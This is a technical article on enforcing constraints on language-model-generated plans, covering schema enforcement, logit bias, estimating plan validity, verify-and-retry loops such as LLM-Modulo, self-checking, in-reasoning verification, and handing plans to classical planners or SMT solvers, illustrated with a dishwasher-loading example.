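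Sometimes enforcement is off without the user noticing. If a request to OpenAI's newer interface doesn't specify whether a tool is strict, OpenAI tries to convert the tool's schema to the strict form. If that fails, the request goes ahead without enforcement, and the only sign is `strict: false` in the response. In vLLM, enforcement can switch off for Qwen3 Coder models when their reasoning mode is on, unless the user sets an extra option.

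A schema that conflicts with the prompt is a better test of whether the schema is enforced than a few well-formed answers. If the prompt asks for a day of the week and the schema allows only the word OPEN, an answer of "Tuesday" means that nothing is enforcing the schema. Well-formed answers don't show enforcement, because a good model usually follows a schema that it has merely read.

### Why a valid format says little about the plan

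If the dishwasher schema also fixes the list's length at four, it accepts all 256 four-action sequences, including the 255 that fail, because it contains no information about the door.

OpenAI warns that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes", and Google tells developers to prepare for answers that fit the schema but are semantically incorrect. Anthropic's guide to strict tools makes a somewhat stronger claim. In its example, a booking system needs a whole number of passengers, and without strict mode the model might write "two". With strict mode, according to Anthropic, the response always contains the number 2. But the schema guarantees only that the value is a whole number, so it would also accept 3 in a booking for two people.

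A schema can cause bad plans. OpenAI notes that the model always tries to follow the schema, which can lead it to make up content when the request doesn't fit. In planning, this is dangerous when no valid plan exists, because a schema with room only for a list of actions forces the model to list some. The remedy is to add another option, such as a field for reporting that no plan exists, and to instruct the model when to use it.

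For a very small task, a format rule can cover the meaning as well. This regular expression accepts only valid plans for the dishwasher:

```
^(OPEN CLOSE ){0,3}OPEN GRAB PUTIN CLOSE$
```

The rule allows the robot to open and close the door up to three times before it loads the plate. With this rule, any model would produce a valid plan unless one of the exceptions above occurs. But whoever wrote the rule had to solve the task first. The approach is more useful when a program derives the rule from the specification, although the number of states is then the usual obstacle.

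### Token probabilities and logit bias

Format rules are now widely available, but access to token probabilities is shrinking, which affects every method that compares likely actions or measures the model's certainty.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its older interface, describes two relevant settings. One returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with the logarithms of their probabilities ("logprobs"). The other, *logit bias*, adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens:

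$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}.$$

At the start of the dishwasher task, GRAB had logit 2 and OPEN had logit 1. A bias of −1 on GRAB makes the two equally likely, and a bias of −100 practically forbids GRAB. But the bias applies to the whole answer, so −100 also forbids GRAB after the door is open, which leaves no valid plan. To forbid GRAB only while the door is closed, the user has to request one action at a time and change the bias between requests. A real action name may also consist of several tokens that occur in other words, and the bias would affect those words too.

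OpenAI warns on the same page that support for settings differs by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for logprobs and randomness unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". (Reasoning is text that the model writes for itself before its answer.) GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models that OpenAI recommends for complex work, don't offer "none", so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer it. A user can therefore get token probabilities from a GPT-6 model only by turning off its reasoning, and for planning the reasoning is probably more useful.

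Logit bias may not work, even though it isn't on the list of settings to remove. The page that describes it covers the older interface, and GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through the newer one. One can test it by sending a request with a bias of −100 on an obvious answer and seeing whether the answer changes.

Even where a provider accepts the setting, it may not work reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tried several GPT-5 models with reasoning turned off. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned only one, and requests for two or more caused a server error. Later in the thread, GPT-5.4 returned 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

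Google has also restricted access to token probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. A developer later asked on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, because the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun that day to reject requests for them, with a message that the model didn't support them. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post by J_Kvt, reports that neither of these models returned probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A third post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that the settings are missing from the interface Google now uses in its own examples. These are reports from individual users, and Google may restore the feature, but a planner that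 relied on it in the previews would have stopped working when they began rejecting requests.

Anthropic's guides to structured output describe only schemas. With Claude models, it is safest to assume access only to text output and a grammar enforced by the provider until a test request shows that more access is available.

Limiting the actions the model can choose from in each request partly substitutes for token-level control. If each action is a separate tool, OpenAI lets the user restrict each request to a subset of the tools, require a call and turn off parallel calls, so the model must make exactly one call. A program that tracks the door could then offer only OPEN at the start and add GRAB once the door is open. In vLLM, the user can do the same with a list of allowed answers. With Anthropic's models, the user can send a schema that lists only the currently allowed actions. Each new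 schema takes extra time to compile, but Anthropic keeps the result for 24 hours after its last use, and the dishwasher would need at most one schema per state. All three methods take one request per action, and the program still needs lookahead to leave out GRAB at the start.

### How often unaided plans fail

A published score is a poor estimate of *p* for another task. In block-stacking experiments by Huang and colleagues, adding one sentence lowered Gemini-3-Flash's direct-planning score from 98% to 59%, and disguising the names as well lowered it to 25%.

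The 98% comes from textbook problems that the model may have seen in training, so it is weak evidence that such a model hardly needs a verifier. Problems with disguised names test whether the model can plan from the stated preconditions and effects alone. A company's own software tools or machine parts fall between these two cases, because their names carry some meaning but the model has never seen a worked plan that uses them. So the lower figures are probably a better guide for an unusual domain with its own rules.

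These scores are also about a year old. Gemini-3-Flash was a fast model of late 2025, Google's examples now use Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the strongest current models are considerably more capable. Results from 2023 and 2024 are of historical interest only. Scores would probably be higher today on all three versions of the problem, but the user has to measure the size of the improvement on a particular task.

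How often plans fail also depends on their length. Suppose a model gets 98% of its eight-action plans right, and every further stretch of eight actions has the same independent chance of an error. Then it gets 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of 80-action plans right and 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of 400-action plans. Independence is a crude assumption, because a model that has found a correct routine can repeat it hundreds of times without a mistake, and one that has lost track of the state tends to make several mistakes in a row. You therefore can't reliably predict scores on long plans from scores on short ones, or the reverse, and it is better to measure *p* separately for short, medium and long tasks.

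A classical planner, a program that searches through possible actions, is a useful comparison if the task is already written in PDDL. It shows which test tasks have a solution and how long a good plan is. If it solves all of them in a few seconds, there may be no reason to use a language model to write the plans.

### Estimating *p* on one's own tasks

The estimate itself is simple. The user collects *n* tasks that resemble the real work, requests one plan for each and counts the *k* plans that the verifier accepts:

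$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{with a 95\% range of about } \hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If 80 of 100 plans are valid, the range is about 72% to 88%. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks. The formula is unreliable when nearly all or nearly none of the plans are valid. For 100 valid plans out of 100, it gives a range of zero width, although a model that fails 3% of the time would produce that result in about one of every twenty such tests.

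It is tempting to save work by using 20 tasks and asking five times for each. This also gives 100 plans, but it can give a much less precise estimate. With *m* tasks and *r* tries per task, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \frac{w}{mr},$$

where σ² measures how much the success rate differs between tasks, and *w* is the average variance between tries at the same task. Suppose the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. Then *w* is zero, and repetition adds no information about *p*. The standard error with 20 tasks is 11 percentage points, however many tries each one gets. With 100 different tasks it is 5.

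Repeated tries show whether the model fails consistently on certain tasks or some of the time on every task. In the example just given, *p* is 50%, and five tries per task still leave half of the tasks unsolved. If the model has an even chance on every task, *p* is also 50%, but five tries produce at least one valid plan 97% of the time. A user who intends to check finished plans and ask again needs to know which case applies. A sensible compromise is to try many tasks once, then try a smaller random sample of them several more times.

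Some details can distort the result:

- The settings have to be the ones that the final system will use. Reasoning effort, the prompt and an enforced schema can all change *p*.
- Refusals, truncated answers and unreadable plans count as failures. But it helps to record them separately from broken preconditions and missed goals, because a schema or a higher token limit can fix some of them and does nothing for the others.
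- The test should include a few impossible tasks if users may pose them. The correct answer there is that no plan exists.
- Errors in the verifier look like errors in the model. If a verifier rejects 17% of valid plans, as the automaton in *Meta-Ctrl* did with the reference plans, a model with a true *p* of 90% appears to have 75%. So it is worth running some known good plans through the verifier first, and reading a sample of the plans that it rejects and accepts.

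### Do stronger models make enforcement unnecessary?

Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on the number of plans and how much harm a bad one does. At 99% validity, a service that executes 1,000 plans a day executes about ten invalid ones. That may be acceptable for draft rotas that a manager reads anyway, but not for plans that cancel airline tickets. Checking a plan before it runs usually takes very little computation compared with generating it.

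Higher validity also reduces the number of requests needed to enforce constraints. If tries are independent, a system that checks finished plans and asks again when one fails needs about two requests per accepted plan at 50% validity and barely more than one at 99%. This partly makes up for the lack of token probabilities. The most capable models, which offer the fewest controls, also need the least correction. A strong model with text-only access and a verifier may therefore do better than a weaker one whose every token the user can steer, but only testing both on the same tasks can settle this.

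The verifier's record of rejections also provides a running estimate of *p*. If the share of rejected plans jumps from 1% to 6% in a week, the provider may have changed the model, or users may have started asking for something new.

As the model improves, however, the verifier's mistakes eventually outnumber the model's. If 990 of 1,000 plans are valid and the verifier wrongly rejects 17% of valid plans, it would block about 168 valid plans along with the ten invalid ones. At that point, improving the specification is more important than improving the model.

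## Checking finished plans and asking again

With text-only access, a user can't influence a plan while the model writes it, but can refuse to execute it. The simplest enforcement method runs each finished plan through the verifier and asks the model for another one if it fails:

```
history = empty
repeat at most N times:
    plan = model(task, history)
    error = verifier(plan)
    if there is no error: release plan and stop
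    add plan and error to history
release nothing
```

N is the budget. In the dishwasher task, suppose the model first proposes GRAB, OPEN, PUTIN, CLOSE. The verifier returns an error at the second action: OPEN needs an empty hand, but the hand is holding the plate. The program adds the plan and the error to the next prompt. If the model then swaps the first two actions, the plan passes.

The error message is accurate, but the step it reports is not the one to fix. The robot was already stuck after GRAB, so a model that follows the message may replace OPEN and keep GRAB. In a longer plan, many steps can separate the reported error from its cause.

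A simpler version, *plain resampling*, keeps no history and sends the same prompt every time, so it depends on randomness in the output. If the software always picks the most probable token, the dishwasher plan starts with GRAB on every attempt, and more attempts won't help.

### Why the loop is sound but not complete

A verifier is sound if it accepts only plans that meet the specification. The loop releases a plan only after the verifier accepts it, so if the verifier is sound, every released plan meets the specification.

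The proof holds no matter what generates the plans. A program that picked four actions at random would be just as safe as the model, though it would need 256 attempts on average. The proof assumes that the verifier checks the same plan that the system releases. If a program turns the model's prose into a list of actions for the verifier, the robot should execute that list and not a second interpretation of the prose. If the kitchen changes during execution, the system needs separate checks at that point.

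Completeness requires the model to propose a valid plan within the budget and the verifier to accept it. If each attempt is valid with probability *p*, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^N, which is above zero unless *p* is 1. With an unlimited budget, the loop would eventually find a valid plan for any *p* above zero, but it would run forever on an impossible task. So when a loop with a limited budget releases nothing, the user can't tell whether the task is impossible or the model just didn't find a valid plan. The verifier can also cause failures by rejecting valid plans. The dishwasher task has only one valid four-action plan, so the loop fails every time if the verifier wrongly rejects it.

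### What a valid plan costs

At the start of the dishwasher task, the model chose OPEN 27% of the time. Suppose it gets the other three actions right in 80% of those cases. Then *p* = 0.27 × 0.8 = 0.216. If attempts are independent, the expected number of attempts E satisfies

$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{1}{p} \approx 4.6,$$

because the user always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, has to start over. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.784¹⁰, or about 9%.

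| *p* | Expected attempts without a limit | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Budget for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 82% | 228 |
| 0.216 | 4.6 | 9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | practically zero | 2 |

Keeping a history of failed plans makes each new prompt longer. If every failed plan and its error take up L tokens, the user sends (0 + 1 + … + 9)L = 45L extra tokens over ten attempts. Plain resampling avoids this, and the user can send all ten requests at once instead of waiting for each answer.

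The table is too optimistic for a mixed set of tasks, because *p* differs from task to task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the problems 27% of the time on average, so ten tries would solve 96% of them if all were equally hard. Using each problem's measured rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On tasks like these, most of the extra tries in a larger budget also fail.

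### When the verifier makes mistakes

For many tasks nobody has a sound verifier, and the check consists of a few tests or another language model's opinion. Let τ be the probability that the verifier accepts a valid plan and *f* the probability that it accepts an invalid one. One attempt then produces an accepted, valid plan with probability *a* = τ*p*, and an accepted plan of any kind with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). According to Iyengar's formula, the loop releases a valid plan with probability

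$$\frac{a}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts a plan, valid or not, within N attempts. The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of accepted plans that are valid, and it doesn't depend on N.

Take a verifier that accepts every valid plan and 2% of invalid ones. At *p* = 0.216, 93% of the accepted plans are valid. At *p* = 0.02 only about half are, because the model writes 49 invalid plans for every valid one, and 2% of 49 is almost one. More attempts don't improve this share:

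| Result at *p* = 0.02 | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| valid plan | 17% | 50% |
| invalid plan | 16% | 49% |
| nothing | 67% | 2% |

With the larger budget, the system returns plans for tasks it would otherwise have left unanswered, but half of those plans are invalid. Lowering *f* to 0.2% would raise the valid share to 91%. Impossible tasks are the worst case because *p* is zero, so every accepted plan is invalid. With ten attempts at *f* = 2%, the system returns an invalid plan for 18% of these tasks.

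*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined this problem for unit tests and language-model judges. The value of *f* depends on the model as well as the verifier. A benchmark's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o, where a more thorough set of tests determined which programs were wrong. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to catch, so the user has to measure *f* again after switching models.

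Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority verdict from nine judge calls instead of one call changed the success rate on those problems by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On a set of science questions, the same change raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points. These are not planning tasks, but shared mistakes limit majority votes on plans in the same way.

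### LLM-Modulo

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known account of the loop for planning. They named their framework LLM-Modulo, loosely after "SAT modulo theories", in which a logic solver works with specialised programs.

The method is a *generate-test-critique* loop, in which the language model proposes a candidate plan and a bank of *critics* evaluates it. *Hard critics* check correctness, such as preconditions, timing and resources. *Soft critics* assess style and preferences, and may themselves be language models. Each critic can have a *reformulator*, which translates the plan into the format the critic needs. A *meta-controller* combines the critics' comments into the next prompt (the *backprompt*), and can also push the model towards a different kind of plan. People help to build the critics once per domain and clarify the task once per problem,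 but they stay out of the loop. Repeated prompting would take up their time, and they may lead the model to the answer without noticing.

The framework is sound because its hard critics are sound. Soft critics don't contribute to this guarantee. The framework's completeness depends on whether the model can generate the relevant candidates.

Kambhampati and colleagues also claimed that language models can't plan or check plans alone. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans had been executable and reached the goal. They then used VAL, a program that validates PDDL plans, as the critic. Within 15 rounds, success reached 82% on Blocksworld, the standard block-stacking domain, and 70% on a delivery domain. It reached only about 10% on a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, because the model seldom proposed anything close to a valid plan. Their claim about models' abilities is now out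 of date, but the argument for soundness doesn't depend on it.

### Travel and scheduling

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the framework on four kinds of task that users pose in ordinary language. They mostly used the benchmarks' own checking code as critics and allowed ten iterations. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with a single direct prompt and with the loop.

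| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries with flights, hotels and meals (180) | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trips through 3 to 10 cities (1,600) | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meetings with friends around a city (1,000) | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Finding a slot in several calendars (1,000) | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

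The loop helped in all twelve cases. With it, GPT-4o reached 83.3% on the calendars, but ten independent attempts at 56.1% would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. Eleven of the twelve results fall short of what independent attempts would give. The exception is GPT-4o on trips, where independent attempts would give 29% and the loop gave 40%, so the critics' comments probably fixed a mistake that the model kept making. Even with the loop, the models solved few of the difficult trips through ten cities. Out of 200, Claude solved 15 instead of 8, GPT-4o solved 6 instead of none, and GPT-4o mini still solved none.

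The guarantee covers only what the critics check. In the meeting task, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the critic checks only that each meeting fits the times and places. So a plan can pass and still leave out friends the traveller could have met.

Some changes to the loop made a large difference. Gundawar and colleagues removed options from the prompt once a critic had ruled them out, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum stay for a five-day visit. This raised GPT-4o's score on itineraries from 21.1% to 36.1%, but raised GPT-4o mini's by only half a point. Asking GPT-4o mini for several plans at a time raised its calendar score from 61.6% to 87.4%, though it meant generating and checking more plans.

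### How much the error message helps

It is natural to assume that the loop works because the model learns from its errors. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this by removing parts of the loop one at a time. They used GPT-4 on 100 instances each of four tasks: reaching 24 with four numbers and basic arithmetic, colouring the points of a graph so that no neighbours match, Blocksworld, and Blocksworld with disguised names. The loops with feedback ran for up to 15 rounds. These are the percentages solved:

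| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound verifier, 15 plain resamples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound verifier, 25 plain resamples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

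Plain resampling kept most of the gain, and with 25 samples it beat every kind of feedback on three of the tasks. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement came largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. The verifier is necessary, since the Blocksworld score was 42% when they chose the most common of 15 answers and 68% when they used the verifier to choose.

In their Blocksworld results, the model solved 87% of the problems when told the first error. When told only "wrong", it solved 60%, fewer than when it was asked afresh each time. So a specific error message helped a lot in a planning task with familiar names, although they write that the level of feedback made very little difference. In the calendar task, Gundawar and colleagues likewise found that saying only "this doesn't work" did worse than full comments, but giving only the first comment did about as well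 as giving them all. Reporting the first error is therefore a sensible default, with some fresh attempts in case the model keeps returning to the same bad plan.

### Letting the model check itself

In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, having GPT-4 check its own answers lowered its success rate on three of the four tasks. Self-checking would have spared the user from writing a verifier, but GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct graph colourings and 97% of the valid plans in disguised Blocksworld, so the loop kept discarding correct answers until time ran out. Success rose from 40% to 55% in ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected 15% of valid plans and accepted 19% of invalid ones.

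Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. Having the model check its own plans raised success on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 85.5%, and a vote among five checks raised it to 89.3%. With a sound validator checking the plans, success was 91.5%.

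The checking prompt seems to explain much of the difference. It included the PDDL definitions of the actions and instructions to go through the plan one action at a time, look up the preconditions, decide whether they hold and write down the new state. On problems with up to seven blocks, this prompt raised the success rate to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues left out the definitions and instructions and just asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning about it, the success rate was 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% of the first attempt.

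Even with the better prompt, the loop can return invalid plans. On the larger problems, self-checking stayed 13 points behind the validator, mainly because the model accepted invalid plans. The procedure also returns its last plan when none has passed the check. The method worked best when the prompt included a file of formal action definitions, but VAL can use the same file to check plans exactly with very little computation. Self-checking makes more sense for requirements that nobody has formalised.

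### What reasoning models change

Most of these experiments used models that wrote their answer with little or no reasoning beforehand. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 62.6%. On 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%.

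Later models did much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, some of which needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best classical planner in the comparison. With random strings in place of all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without any help, averaged about 97% on four domains from PlanBench, an older and easier benchmark. Checking plans and asking again can add little to a score that high.

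These models still need a verifier. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded the ones that failed, because the model doesn't guarantee a valid plan. Performance also varies widely with difficulty. In *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark about reasoning in topological space, GPT-6 Astra completed 82% of the easy planning episodes and 18% of the hard ones. If such tasks had a verifier and attempts were independent, the easy episodes would take 1.2 attempts on average and the hard ones 5.6.

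Reasoning models need fewer attempts, but each attempt takes longer. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on a Blocksworld problem, while the classical planner Fast Downward took 0.12 seconds. They suggest that a cheaper model in a loop can sometimes match a reasoning model for less money. Putting o1 in a loop with a sound verifier also improved its results.

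Impossible tasks are still hard to handle. Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model o1-preview correctly identified 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Those 54 plans do no harm if a sound verifier checks them, because it rejects them all. But a plan verifier can't check the answer "no plan exists", because there is no plan to run. o1-preview wrongly gave that answer on 11.5% of solvable problems with disguised names. The loop should therefore treat "no plan exists" as another failed attempt, or pass the task to a program that can search all the possibilities.

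### Checking a plan while the model is still reasoning

A reasoning model may consider several plans before it answers, but an ordinary loop checks only the last one. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes reach a valid plan in their reasoning and then abandon it. The clearest case was a 32-billion-parameter model that failed on 32 of 100 tasks in Miconic, a domain about lifts. In 27 of those failures, the model had produced a valid plan earlier in its reasoning. This happened in only 2 of 54 failures in the other four domains combined, so the problem may be less general than the Miconic result suggests.

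SafeInferCom checks plans during the reasoning. It watches for words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", which often mark a change of direction. At such a point, it pauses the model and opens a side branch in which the same model writes out, as a list of actions, the plan that its reasoning implies so far. VAL checks the list, the program deletes the branch, and what happens next depends on the result:

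| Result | What the program does |
|---|---|
| The plan is valid | stops the model and releases this plan |
| No violation, but the goal isn't reached yet | lets the reasoning continue |
| An action violates a rule | inserts the error into the reasoning |
| The same violation three times in a row | inserts a request to rethink the whole plan |

If the dishwasher model reasons "grab the plate, then open the door… wait", the side branch yields GRAB, OPEN. The verifier rejects OPEN, and the model receives the error before it finishes the plan. The program also checks the plan when the model is about to stop reasoning, and makes it continue if the plan isn't valid.

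This takes more than text-only access. The user must be able to:

- read the full reasoning while the model writes it;
- pause generation and branch off from that point;
- save and restore the state of the generation, which consists of the stored results for the earlier text (the *KV cache*) and the state of the random number generator;
- insert text into the reasoning and prevent the model from ending it.

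The method doesn't require token probabilities, training the model, or interpreting its internal activations. The program only stores and reloads the activations in the KV cache. Reusing the cache cut the average time on Blocksworld from 156 to 121 seconds. Users can do all of this with an open-weight model they run themselves, but not through a service that returns only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning.

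Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 500 tasks in five domains. "Ordinary loop" means checking the finished plan and returning the error to the model, for up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with average output tokens in brackets.

| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4 (2,720) | 54.8 (2,808) | 82.8 (1,955) |
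| Ordinary loop | 13.6 (4,861) | 83.2 (4,014) | 92.6 (2,290) |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2 (3,953) | 78.2 (3,220) | 93.2 (2,337) |
| Both together | 19.6 (4,463) | 90.8 (3,952) | 98.4 (2,119) |

Text-only access is enough to get most of the improvement for the two larger models. The ordinary loop beat SafeInferCom alone at 14B and came within a point of it at the other sizes. The extra access helps when the user combines the two methods, which adds 6 to 8 points to the ordinary loop and saves a few tokens. For the 32B model, the combination also cut the average time from 151 to 116 seconds.

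The comparison omits plain resampling with a verifier. If each attempt had an independent 54.8% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 90.8% of the time, the same as the combined method's score at 14B. Real attempts are not independent, so resampling would probably do worse, but Stechly and colleagues showed that it can account for much of a loop's gain.

In VirtualHome, a household simulator, SafeInferCom raised the 14B model's success rate from 20% to 59%. Combining it with the ordinary loop raised the rate to 69% and used more than six times as many tokens as a single attempt. Xu and colleagues don't report a VirtualHome result for the ordinary loop alone, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on the extra access.

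In a sample of 128 checkpoints, the side branch's list of actions agreed with a human reading of the reasoning 87.5% of the time. An error in the list can send the model a misleading message or hide a good plan, but it can't make the system release a bad one, because SafeInferCom releases exactly the list that VAL has accepted. The models can also ignore error messages. In Blocksworld, a model sometimes used up its remaining budget trying to move a block that still had another on top. Fast Downward, a planner that doesn't use a language model, solved all 500 tasks.

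## Letting a solver find or repair the plan

In the second family of methods that need only text, the language model describes the problem in a formal language, and a separate solver, such as a classical planner, constraint solver or numerical optimiser, finds the plan. A solver that searches systematically can prove that a task is impossible, which a checking loop can't do however many plans it rejects.

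### The dishwasher as a planning problem

A classical planner reads two files. The domain file defines the facts and actions and stays the same for every task in that kitchen. The problem file gives the starting state and the goal.

```
(define (domain dishwasher)
  (:requirements :negative-preconditions)
  (:predicates (on-table) (in-hand) (inside) (open))
  (:action OPEN  :precondition (and (not (open)) (not (in-hand)))
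                 :effect (open))
  (:action GRAB  :precondition (and (on-table) (not (in-hand)))
                 :effect (and (in-hand) (not (on-table))))
  (:action PUTIN :precondition (and (in-hand) (open))
                 :effect (and (inside) (not (in-hand))))
  (:action CLOSE :precondition (and (open) (not (in-hand)))
                 :effect (not (open))))

(define (problem load-plate)
  (:domain dishwasher)
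  (:init (on-table))
  (:goal (and (inside) (not (open)))))
```

Any fact that doesn't appear under `:init` is false at the start, so the door is closed.

The simplest complete method is breadth-first search, which visits every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on.

| Actions | New states | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | table, open; hand, closed | – |
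| 2 | hand, open | CLOSE leads back to the start; "hand, closed" allows no action |
| 3 | inside, open | – |
| 4 | inside, closed | this is the goal |

The planner follows the path back and returns OPEN, GRAB, PUTIN, CLOSE. No valid plan is shorter, because the search would have found it earlier. The planner needs only one lookup to deal with the dead end where the language model got stuck about three times out of four.

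Now suppose the user adds the overcautious rule that the robot must never open the door, which amounts to deleting OPEN. The search reaches two states, "table, closed" and "hand, closed", and finds no others, which proves that no plan exists.

The two states also form a certificate that another program can check. The checker only has to confirm that the start is one of them, that no action leads out of the pair and that neither is the goal. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa et al., 2026) points to planners that produce certificates of unsolvability for an independent checker.

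### What the solver's answer means

A sound and complete planner can give three kinds of answer, and each is about the problem as written.

| Answer | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A plan | Every precondition holds and the plan reaches the goal. If the planner is optimal, no valid plan costs less. |
| "No plan exists" | The written problem is impossible. |
| Out of time or memory | Nothing |

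If the model omits `(on-table)` from the problem file, GRAB is never possible. The planner then correctly proves that the file has no solution, even though the actual robot could load the plate. A proof of impossibility is therefore a good reason to reread the files before telling the user that the task can't be done.

### From LLM+P to travel planning

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) established the pattern. An expert wrote the domain file, GPT-4 translated each task into a problem file, and the planner Fast Downward solved it. GPT-4 then translated the plan into English. On 20 Blocksworld tasks, GPT-4 alone solved 30%, and GPT-4 with the planner solved 90%. In a domain about mixing cocktails, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. In Floortile, where robots paint patterns on tiles, it stayed at 0%.

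Most failures came from missing facts. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out which tiles were connected, so the problem it wrote had no solution. The prompt included one solved example of a problem file, and without it the method solved nothing in any of the seven domains.

Travel requests involve dates, prices and preferences, which fit a constraint solver better than a list of actions. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, had a model turn each request into Python code for Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 looks for values of the variables that make every condition true. For a five-day trip to two cities, let $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the days of the three journeys, counting from day 0. The code then requires

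$$t_0 = 0, \qquad t_0 < t_1 < t_2, \qquad t_2 = 4,$$

along with further conditions for the budget, hotels and restaurants.

On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips within the United States, the system met every requirement for 93.9% of 1,000 test requests when Claude 3 Opus wrote the code. With Mistral Large the rate was 67.8%, so the result depends heavily on how well the model translates requests into code. When o1-preview wrote the itineraries itself, it succeeded on 10.0% of 180 requests. These models are two years old, and a current model would probably do much better without a solver.

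The treatment of impossible requests has held up better. When the conditions contradict each other, Z3 can return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of them that can't all be met together. For example, the user might want a non-stop flight between two cities that have none. The model then looks up alternatives and suggests a change. The user accepts or refuses it, and the solver runs again.

Hao and colleagues tested this with simulated users, most of whom refused to give up one particular requirement. Within 20 rounds, the system found a feasible trip in 81.6% of cases for 39 impossible international requests and in 91.7% for 12 impossible American ones. Without the solver, the success rate was about 25% on both sets, though the model had only one round to suggest changes. The plan meets the revised request, so the user has to agree to each change.

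Another design has the model fill in a form, which a fixed program passes to the solver. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), a survey, describes a travel planner in which the model writes the request as JSON for a mixed-integer linear programming solver. A fixed program leaves less room for coding errors, but *CRAFT* (2026) points out that it supports only a fixed set of constraints. If the form has no field for a user's condition, the plan may not meet it.

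*CRAFT* also criticises the benchmarks. TravelPlanner takes travel times from a table, so a system can get a perfect score without computing a route. A score of 93.9% therefore doesn't show that a system can work out which roads the traveller should take.

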